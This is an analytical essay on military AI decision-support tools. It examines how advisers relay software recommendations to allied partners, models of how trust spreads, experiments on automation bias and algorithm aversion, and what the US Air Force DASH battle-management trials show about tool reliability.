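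Advisers have since gained more ways to pass on a machine's work. In April, the *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin* (SAG-U and NSATU, 2026), which Stumpf's old headquarters publishes with its NATO counterpart, invited readers to search for lessons from Ukraine with a "MAVEN LLM Tool". An adviser who uses it may pass a language model's answer to a partner in ordinary conversation, and the partner may never learn where it came from.

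### Endorse, qualify or withhold

Suppose the software reports rocket launchers in a wood and proposes that the partner shell it. The adviser can endorse the recommendation, qualify it or withhold it. Nobody seems to have compared these choices in an experiment, so the table sets out what one would expect from each.

| Choice | What the partner hears | If the launchers are there | If the wood is empty |
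|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | "There are launchers in that wood." | The adviser gains credit. | The adviser takes the blame, and the partner may start to doubt earlier advice. |
| Qualify | "The software has found launchers. It is often wrong about woods, and nobody has confirmed these." | The adviser gains some credit, unless the launchers leave while the partner waits for confirmation. | The warning was right, so most of the blame falls on the software. |
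| Withhold | Nothing | The partner may lose soldiers. If it finds out what the adviser knew, the relationship may not recover. | Nobody notices, so the adviser gains nothing. |

Qualifying the machine's recommendations, which looks like the safest option, works only if the adviser does it selectively, because a partner who hears the same warning every time will learn to ignore it. A useful warning also has to be specific, but secrecy rules may forbid the adviser to say which sensor produced a detection or why it might be wrong.

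If an adviser endorses a recommendation without mentioning that it came from software, the partner cannot tell the machine's errors from the adviser's own. A bad detection can then discredit the adviser's opinion on unrelated subjects, such as whether a bridge will hold a tank. But an adviser who answers every complaint with "the system said so" will also lose standing, because the partner could get the same answer directly from the software.

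Withholding a tool's advice is tempting for an adviser who worries about reputation, because the partner is the one who loses out when good advice is held back, and will rarely know. So advisers may well be slower to pass on the tool's output than its accuracy justifies, especially early on, when one visible failure could undo months of rapport.

Legal advisers have less freedom in this choice, because a lawyer's opinion is of little use without its reasons. Under the law of armed conflict, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also refrain from attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A lawyer has to connect these rules to facts about what the object is, how anyone knows, who is nearby and what the attack would achieve. A 90 percent confidence score from a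 computer vision model helps establish what the object is, but not whether a family is in the next house.

A lawyer can seldom simply endorse a machine's recommendation. More often the advice will be conditional, for example that a strike is lawful if a second source confirms that the vehicle is still there and the street is empty. Giving reasons for the advice also gives the lawyer some protection. If the strike goes wrong, an inquiry can compare those reasons with what people knew at the time. A lawyer who reasoned well from bad information may keep the commander's confidence, but one who relied on the software's ranking would have no reasoning to defend.

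Jones cites reports that directives from Pentagon and intelligence lawyers also restricted the targeting information the Americans could give Ukraine, at a time when Washington worried that Russia could call it a party to the war. The Americans spoke of "points of interest" where soldiers would normally say "targets". If coordinates fail to arrive, a partner who doesn't know the reasons for such limits cannot tell whether a lawyer has stopped the coordinates or the adviser doubts the data.

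### A model of how trust spreads

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed research on people working with AI in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Their committee judged that trust in a system depends partly on its reputation, which depends partly on gossip. Guo, Yang and Shi have tried to put this process into equations. Their Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model covers teams of several people and several robots, in which a person may know a robot at first hand, through a colleague, or both.

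The model represents a person's trust in a machine as a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, a stands for good experience and b for bad. The mean of the distribution is the person's expected level of trust:

t = a / (a + b)

When the person works with the machine directly, each success increases a and each failure increases b, by amounts that differ from person to person.

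A colleague's report has a weaker effect. Let r be the trust in the machine that the colleague reports, c the listener's trust in the colleague, and w the weight that the listener gives to favourable reports. If r is higher than t, then b stays the same and

new a = a + w × c × (r − t)

If r is lower than t, then a stays the same and

new b = b + v × c × (t − r)

where v is the weight for unfavourable reports. A report that matches what the listener already thinks changes nothing, and a report from someone the listener doesn't trust at all (c = 0) has no effect either.

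In an invented example, a partner officer has a = b = 4, so the officer's trust in a targeting tool is 0.50. Both weights are 5.

| Adviser's reported trust in the tool | Officer's trust in the adviser | Calculation | Officer's new trust in the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (4 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.4) / 9.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (4 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.4) / 8.4 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 / (8 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.4) | 0.41 |

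A trusted adviser moves the officer almost four times as far as a distrusted one, but still not close to 0.9. An officer with more prior experience (a = b = 40) also starts at 0.50, but the trusted adviser's praise would raise that only to 0.51. If the model is right, advisers have the most influence over partners who have never used the tool, who are also the least able to tell whether the praise is deserved.

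Guo, Yang and Shi tested the model on 30 people, who worked in 15 pairs on a search and detection task with two drones. The model tracked changes in their trust well and significantly outperformed a baseline model. This is decent evidence that people update their opinion of a machine through colleagues as well as through their own use of it, but the experiment doesn't provide values of w and v for an artillery officer.

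### From drone teams to advisory missions

Other experiments agree with parts of the model. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and a behavioural study that gave participants incentives. Both found that a teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted a person's own, and that the link disappeared when the person thought the teammate less trustworthy. The equations predict this when c is close to zero.

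A comparison of friends and strangers fits the model less well. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs through 15 sessions of a simulated search for threats, with two drones of different reliability whose suggestions they could reject. Friends trusted each other substantially more than strangers did. The model implies that friends should also have influenced each other's opinion of the drones more, but the difference was not significant.

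The study may have been too small to detect a difference. Or friendship may increase trust in a person's goodwill but not in their judgement of drones. If so, rapport won't do much to persuade a partner's headquarters to adopt a tool. Months of shared meals may convince a Ukrainian colonel that an American adviser means well, but the colonel would still want to know whether the adviser has seen the software work.

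In the experiment most like a coalition, Duan et al. had 40 people fly simulated reconnaissance missions in pairs of linked teams, each with two humans and one AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams, and members of the other team were especially likely to pick up distrust by word of mouth. People also favoured the opinions of their own side. In the TIP model, this means v is larger than w. If v were 10 in the example above, an adviser's bad report would lower the officer's trust to 0.34, while an equally strong good report would still raise it only to 0.59.

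An advisory mission resembles these experiments in that the partner hears a recommendation and keeps the final decision. But two differences would weaken the adviser's influence. Teammates in a drone task have little reason to exaggerate, whereas the partner knows that an adviser's government may be promoting a product or trying to limit escalation. The partner also belongs to a different army, so the favouritism that Duan et al. found between two groups of US-based participants could well be stronger. In addition, the partner's statements are less reliable than a participant's ratings, because a government that needs ammunition may praise the donor's software out of politeness, much as Ukraine hid its plans out of caution.

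Other differences favour the adviser. Fifteen sessions is a short time compared with months in the same building, and the partner in a drone experiment can usually form an opinion without help. In a war with secret sources, the adviser's word may be the partner's only information about the tool. It seems reasonable to expect the direction of these effects, and perhaps the advantage of distrust over trust, to hold in advisory missions, though the sizes could be quite different.

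### When the adviser is wrong about the machine

A respected adviser can also persuade a partner to trust a bad tool. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with AI, and found that a trustworthy colleague could start the spread of either trust or distrust. A generally trustworthy colleague can still be wrong about a particular system. The TIP equation for reports has no term for the machine's actual reliability, so the officer's trust in the example moves to 0.59 whether the tool is excellent or useless.

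Repetition makes this worse. Suppose three equally trusted advisers each tell the officer that they trust the tool at 0.9. In the model, the officer's trust rises from 0.50 to 0.59, then 0.64, then 0.68. But if all three formed their opinion at the same company demonstration, the officer has heard one piece of evidence three times. This could easily happen with a system like Maven, because many headquarters use versions of it and their officers talk to one another.

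The United States has made a comparable mistake about people. In *Systems Thinking* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Robert Schafer of the Center for Army Lessons Learned writes that American assessments of the Afghan forces were wrong for years. With uniforms, equipment and tactics like the American army's, those forces looked capable from a distance, but they collapsed under Taliban pressure once US forces had left. Schafer blames assessments that counted training and equipment but missed factors such as the will to fight, and he argues that closer relationships with partners would make assessments more accurate.

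That is only partly convincing. Advisers worked with Afghan units for much of the war, and an adviser who grows close to a partner, or whose career depends on the partner's progress, may be slow to report bad news. The same could happen to an officer who has spent a year introducing an AI tool to an allied headquarters.

Direct experience can correct an undeserved endorsement if the partner sees the failures. If each failure adds 1 to b, two failures would lower the trust of the officer in the example from 0.59 back to 0.49. A gunner who fires at an empty wood may learn of the mistake from a drone crew within minutes. But a wrong label on a house may stay hidden for years, as the deaths at Hawija did, and meanwhile the partner counts the strike as a success. The adviser's trustworthiness matters most when failures stay hidden in this way.

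An adviser can reduce the risk by reporting evidence along with an opinion. From a statement like "I have watched it for two months, always in open country, and it missed about one vehicle in five," a partner learns what the adviser knows and the limits of that knowledge, whereas "I trust it" gives the partner little to examine. Likewise, the first target chosen in Wiesbaden was sensible because it stood still and the Ukrainians could check for themselves whether the Americans had been right.

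## Do people weigh a machine's advice differently from a human's?

American cadets identifying aircraft treated advice from software and from a human analyst almost alike, whereas Israeli soldiers deciding whether to approve a strike preferred the human's advice. The experiments give little support to writers on military AI who expect officers to defer to machines, or to those who expect officers to ignore them. People's own skill, and how much they can see for themselves, seem to matter at least as much as the source of the advice.

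### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists often study advice by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's and letting them revise their own. The weight of advice is the share of the gap that they close:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an intelligence officer estimates that an enemy brigade has 40 working tanks. Software suggests 60, and the officer settles on 45. The weight given to the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. An officer who ignored the advice would score 0, and one who adopted it would score 1. Researchers can measure how much the source matters by telling some participants that a figure came from an analyst and others that the same figure came from an algorithm, then comparing the average weights.

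Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how accurate the officer and the software are. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

w = s² / (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the officer's error (the standard deviation) and a is that of the software's. An officer who is usually off by 20 tanks, with software that is usually off by 10, should use a weight of 400/500 = 0.8 and answer 56. If the officer were the more accurate of the two by the same margin, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.25 would be nearly perfect. A low weight can therefore reflect distrust or good judgement.

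Many military decisions have only two answers, such as friend or enemy. The weight of advice is then either 0 or 1, and it is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer, because the denominator is zero. Researchers instead count how often people switch answers and sort the results into four outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
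| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion gets less attention but can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it.

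### The aircraft experiment

That paper compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier experiment, reported in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), on 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Kahn and colleagues selected the participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university, then gave the cadets the same task the civilians had done.

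1. Participants learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.
2. They practise on five clear pictures with no time limit, and find out after each one whether they were right.
3. They judge ten aircraft with some features hidden, in 10 or 7 seconds each.
4. After each judgement a "team member" offers an identification, and they keep or change their answer.

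The team member is either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions describe it as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. In each of these four cases, the advice is randomly right or wrong, which makes eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants cannot reach the team, so their first answer is final.

The cadets changed their answers in 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 11.6 percent for the civilians. They switched more often when the adviser was labelled as well tested (8.5 percent) than when it was not (4.6 percent), but about as often when it was labelled as human (6.1 percent) as when it was labelled as AI (6.5 percent). The young civilians barely responded to either label.

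In the full sample of 9,000, people switched their answers most often for a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing they preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained analyst to make more mistakes than a half-trained algorithm.

### Two sets of switching rates

The descriptive statistics elsewhere in the West Point paper give much higher switching rates, 23 percent for the civilians and 14 percent for the cadets. The paper does not explain the difference, but the lower rates nearly add up to the higher ones.

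| Share of cases with a switch | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Human advice | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| *Sum of the two* | *23.2%* | *12.6%* |
| Well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| *Sum of the two* | *23.1%* | *13.1%* |
| Descriptive statistics | 23% | 14% |

Kahn and colleagues seem to have divided, for example, the switches that followed AI advice by all the rounds with advice, including those with a human adviser. The cadets' sums are slightly below 14 percent, so this may not be the whole explanation. If it is roughly right, the figures in the text are about half the true rates. Cadets changed their answers in about 17 percent of the rounds with a well-tested adviser and 9 percent of those with an adviser still in testing. The comparison between the two labels still holds, but 6.5 percent is probably about half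 the actual rate at which cadets take advice.

Even the corrected rates include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving no reason to switch. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, about half of it should have contradicted the participant, regardless of skill. If people switched only when contradicted, the civilians switched in about 46 percent of disagreements and the cadets in about 28 percent, which is the closest this experiment comes to a weight of advice.

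### How often wrong advice misled people

Kahn and colleagues examined errors only in rounds with AI advice on the easier pictures. Civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of these rounds (143 of 1,592) and cadets in 3.9 percent (20 of 516). These totals, too, seem to include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In a regression restricted to wrong advice, the estimated rates were 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets. Cadets still switched to a wrong answer less than half as often, though their estimate is based on few mistakes.

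Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so they had more chances to be misled, yet they were misled fewer times.

The figures for algorithm aversion are much less useful. The paper reports almost identical rates, 45.1 percent for civilians and 44.4 percent for cadets, and concludes that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But only about half the advice was right, so the cadets' figure would mean that they rejected right advice in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received it. Since they had identified most aircraft correctly during practice, the count must include many people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The paper acknowledges that its measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore shows that cadets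 were harder to mislead than civilians, but it does not show whether they were better at accepting a correction.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues believe that military education and exposure to AI gave the cadets better calibrated trust, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches every cadet the basics of AI, and made leadership alongside machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One (2026) reported less cautiously that these efforts "seemed to work".

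There is some evidence for this. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on knowledge of AI. They found AI more exciting than the civilians did but were much less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. In the nine-country experiment, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 percent among people with the least AI background to 25 percent among those in the middle, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Switching can be a good decision, so this pattern alone doesn't show bias. It is more telling that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with more AI background used AI advice more accurately.

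The main rival explanation is skill. In practice the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians managed 52 percent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has every reason to take advice. Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the adviser is right, with independent errors. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

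q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

Suppose a cadet and a civilian both believe that the AI is right 70 percent of the time. The cadet's own first answer has a 77 percent chance of being right, so the AI is right in only 41 percent of their disagreements and the cadet should keep the first answer. The civilian's has a 52 percent chance, so the AI is right in 68 percent of their disagreements and the civilian should switch. Both trust the AI equally and act sensibly, but an experimenter would see the cadet resist its advice and the civilian follow it.

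The nine-country data fit this explanation, because skilled members of the public behaved rather like the West Point cadets. People with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every practice picture wrong. The high scorers switched about 20 percent of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the low scorers hardly distinguished between the two.

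Skill may not fully explain the cadets' lower error rate, because the difference remains after controlling for practice scores, though those scores are based on only five pictures per person. In the same regression, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI had a significant effect, which weakens the case that AI education protected the cadets. The cause could instead be some other part of military training, or the kind of person West Point admits. The cadets also all served in one country's army, while the civilians came from nine countries.

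The comparison also has a timing problem, because the civilians took part in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the task needs no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. Testing civilian students again in 2025 would have helped to separate the effect of West Point from the effect of that spread.

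"Calibrated" also seems too strong, because the well-tested adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the untested one. Participants could not know that, and it is sensible to prefer a tested tool. But because about half of all the advice was wrong, a cadet who was right 77 percent of the time would have done best to ignore it. An experiment with such poor advice cannot show whether the same cadets would follow a tool that was right 95 percent of the time.

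Cadets and civilians had similar general trust in AI, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but relied on it to quite different degrees. This is a good reason not to predict behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

### When civilians may die

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes a study of strike decisions conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.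 More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

A preference for human intelligence, which they call algorithm aversion, is a mistake only if the machine's intelligence is at least as good. Unlike a question about a picture of an aircraft, a proposed strike also has no known correct answer. The experiment does show that the source can affect the decision when the stakes are high and the evidence is thin. A partner who receives only coordinates from an adviser faces such a decision. An adviser who doesn't mention that software found the target may therefore get approval for a strike that the partner would otherwise have questioned.

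Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the experiment. The paper, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, cites reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an AI targeting system. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about such hurried decisions was probably wrong, and that the real problem was that commanders accepted low confidence levels. If so, the operators may have been following the rules they were given, which would be a failure of command rather than automation bias in the psychological sense.

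Field conditions could still produce more deference than an experiment does. Participants know that researchers are watching and judge only a few cases, while an operator may judge hundreds. Shereshevsky imagines an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, compared with a hundred a year from a human process. Accuracy can also make people complacent. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has checked 200 correct detections has little reason to expect an error in the next one, and participants who see ten pictures of aircraft don't get that experience.

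### Seeing for oneself

In 2024, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched film of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct labels nor the wrong ones made a significant difference to the trainees' choices (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*).

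Participants made enough mistakes that accurate labels could have helped substantially. In one set of clips, they were much less likely to choose correctly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted what they saw, or ignored the labels because they had been warned that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

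In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), participants were less accurate when an AI gave them wrong advice, even though they had been told that it was imperfect and that the final judgement was theirs. Seventeen people in virtual reality looked through a drone's camera in poor visibility, and a coloured marker showed whether the AI classified each object as a target. They were right 87 to 90 percent of the time when the AI was right, 50 percent when a fast AI was wrong, and 61 percent when a slower one was wrong.

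The Australians watched clips of about 20 seconds and could see what the stranger was doing, while the drone operators had 2.5 seconds and a poor view. People probably rely on the machine when they have too little time or information to judge for themselves, though the two experiments differ in other ways. The drone experiment is also weaker evidence about the effect of speed than its title suggests. The fast AI was designed to be less accurate than the slow one, and participants may have treated the two differently for that reason.

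### What officers say they trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed more senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, using a conjoint experiment. In this kind of survey, respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgement. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, Lushenko varied nine features, covering how forces would use the AI, with what results and under what oversight.

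In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports that officers trusted AI for strategic decisions more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and when a human kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and international oversight increased their trust. Officers in a coalition might therefore see common rules as a reason to use a tool, although one would expect them to see the rules as a burden. Lushenko adds that a study of senior British officers found largely the same considerations.

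These answers describe attitudes to imaginary machines, and officers may act differently with real ones. An earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), argues that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. They might do so because the enemy has something similar or because a superior expects it. A senior officer's approval therefore gives a partner only weak evidence that the system works.

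### Do people with AI do better than either alone?

Supporters of human-machine teaming hope that people and AI will correct each other's mistakes. Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, cite a case from 2005 in which amateur chess players working with computers beat both grandmasters and chess programs. But Lushenko cites 2024 research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI working together tend to do worse than the better of the two would alone.

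To see how that can happen, suppose a person identifies 77 percent of aircraft correctly, as the cadets did in practice, a good tool identifies 90 percent, and their errors are independent.

| Who is right | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 69.3% |
| Only the tool | 20.7% |
| Only the person | 7.7% |
| Neither | 2.3% |

If the person could always tell who was right, the pair would score 97.7 percent. If the person instead adopts the tool's answer in 28 percent of disagreements, roughly the cadets' rate, whether or not the tool is right, the pair scores about 81 percent. That is better than the person alone but well below the tool. The pair can beat the tool only if the person sometimes notices when it is wrong. For example, if the person followed the tool in 95 percent of the cases where only the tool was right and 40 percent of those where only the person was right, the pair would score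 nearly 94 percent.

A headquarters that must keep a human in charge may learn more by comparing how its staff perform with the tool and without it. By that comparison, the pair at 81 percent is an improvement. A commander should still know if the human check is lowering accuracy, because the reason for keeping it must then be something else, such as legal responsibility or the ability to handle the unexpected. As an example of the latter, Cohen and colleagues cite the airline pilots who landed on the Hudson River after geese disabled both engines, relying very little on the cockpit's decision aids.

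Adding more people does not reliably correct for an AI's wrong advice. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' answers into simulated groups of eight. When the slow AI gave wrong advice, the groups still reached 100 percent accuracy because different people made different mistakes. When the fast AI did, they reached only 74 percent because too many people made the same mistake at the same time. Members of these simulated groups could not talk to each other, and discussion among real colleagues might have corrected some errors or introduced others.

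## What test results justify trust before operational use?

A partner has good reason to trust a tool before operational use if it has passed many independent tests in conditions like those of the operation and the partner can see where it failed. The public evidence falls well short of this. The most informative results come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments. In the third, the best AI planner produced viable plans at twice the rate of the people it competed with, but the published accounts leave out how many problems it solved. A claim that a tool has been tested can also persuade people to trust it regardless of how good the testing was, as happened with the West Point cadets.

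### The DASH experiments

Each DASH tests software for one of the decisions that air battle managers make as they direct aircraft during a fight. The Air Force split command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, so that companies could write a small program for each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Over two weeks in Las Vegas, developers watch crews at work, write a tool and improve it with the crews' advice.

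| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What can we do about this object? | Which weapon system suits this target? | What else does the attack need, and when? |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team | 6 companies, 1 Air Force team |
| Operators | American, Canadian | American | American, Canadian, British |
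| Reported speed | 7 times faster | 16 times faster | Up to 90% faster |
| Reported quality | Errors on a par with people | Errors on a par with people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first round. Crews worked through one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools, and they produced three times as many valid solutions with the tools. Since every crew did the unaided scenario first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the tools first would have removed that doubt.

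In the second round, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the series, said that the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. Claude's times imply a 120-fold gain in speed, far above the official sixteen-fold, so the two figures probably measure different things.

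Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third round people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had arrived sceptical, said that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. An 80 percent solution saves time if the user can quickly find what is missing, but the user may not notice an omission such as the effect of cloud on a sensor.

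The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that the tools hallucinated, but it concerns DASH 2. Its example is a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, which is a bad plan rather than an invented fact. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said that nobody observed hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley's article defines hallucinations as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which is broad enough to cover even the best tool's 3 percent of unviable plans. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as inventing an aircraft.

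At least two further rounds took place in 2026. In May, an experiment called MASH linked tools for all three decisions into one chain, with Space Force members in the crews and four allied nations observing (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). One captain said that a team which had needed up to an hour for one tasking could now complete five or six. Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). In July, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Neither official account gives the share of plans that were viable.

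A tool's accuracy matters more when tools form a chain, because each passes its errors to the next. If three tools are each right 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and go uncorrected, about 91 percent (0.97³) of the final plans will be sound. If software made all 13 battle management decisions with the same accuracy, the figure would be about 67 percent.

### What 97 percent leaves out

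The published figure for DASH 3 is the best tool's score, and the weaker tools' scores are missing. A headquarters that buys one of the others may get something much worse. The best tool's score may also have been due to luck. If seven equally good tools each had an 85 percent chance of solving any problem, there would be roughly a 74 percent chance that at least one would solve 19 or more in a test of 20. The organisers could check for luck by testing the winner on new problems.

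The human operators' 48 percent is also hard to interpret. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund explains that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. The operators had to absorb about 20 pages of new documents. They worked with unclassified approximations of their usual systems and data, because approval to connect new software to the real ones might have taken months. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

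The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings so that its algorithm could process them. The experiment therefore compared a tool using well-prepared data with badly prepared people. Those conditions might be realistic for the first hour of an unexpected crisis, if someone has time to prepare the data, but the results are less relevant to an operation that a staff has planned for weeks. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

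Joint operations often push people outside their training. DASH 2 included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and satellites. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one sergeant said he lacked the training to fully use other services' systems. A tool that suggests a satellite to someone who would only have thought of an aircraft is useful, but that person is also badly placed to notice when the satellite is the wrong choice.

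*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes similar behaviour at the US Marine Corps staff college, where students were more likely to consult a language model on subjects outside their own specialty. Joint staffs could reduce the risk by having a naval officer check the naval part of each plan, though this would use up some of the time the tool had saved.

Checking an AI tool's output could use up much of the time the tool saves. If a planner needs two minutes to check each of ten courses of action, the checks take 20 minutes, longer than the unaided crews in DASH 2 needed to write three plans. A planner who checks only the top three needs six minutes but has to rely on the machine's ranking to rule out the other seven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey recommends starting with narrow uses in which people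 still have a good idea of what the result should look like. Generating 6,000 options in an hour goes well beyond such uses.

The accounts of DASH 3 leave out who judged the plans, by what criteria, and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an older, more careful experiment, which tested CADET, a planning aid from the early 2000s, on five brigade-sized scenarios. Researchers gave the machine's plans and those of human staffs the same visual style, then assigned them at random to nine serving officers for grading. The officers graded the two about equally, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the human ones around 16 person-hours.

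Even an impartial evaluator can judge only whether a plan looks sound. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying too much on numbers when assessing plans, citing the United States' use of body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Playing each plan against a human opponent would be a more demanding test than asking an officer to approve it.

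Tests can also compare AI with conventional optimisation methods, not only with people. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* found that AI typically did worse than these methods on well-defined planning problems, though it could adapt better when the situation changed. Matching weapons to targets seems fairly well defined, so an older and more transparent algorithm might have competed well in DASH 2.

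Enemy interference is probably the most serious omission. The crews faced a simulated enemy, but the accounts give no results for tools that received false reports, lost a sensor or worked from jammed data. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as airfield closures. The round with the 97 percent result may therefore not have tested for the cloud error that Claude described in the previous round.

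HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes an experimental target recogniser that did well in perfect conditions but very badly in a new context.

DASH mainly helps the Air Force decide what software to ask for. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the underlying scheme, told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists, but we're trying to exercise the scientific method." The results are good evidence that such tools are worth developing, but a partner deciding whether to act on a tool's advice needs to know how often it fails.

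### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a tool fails on an unknown share *p* of problems. The chance that it completes *n* independent problems without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty.

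| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

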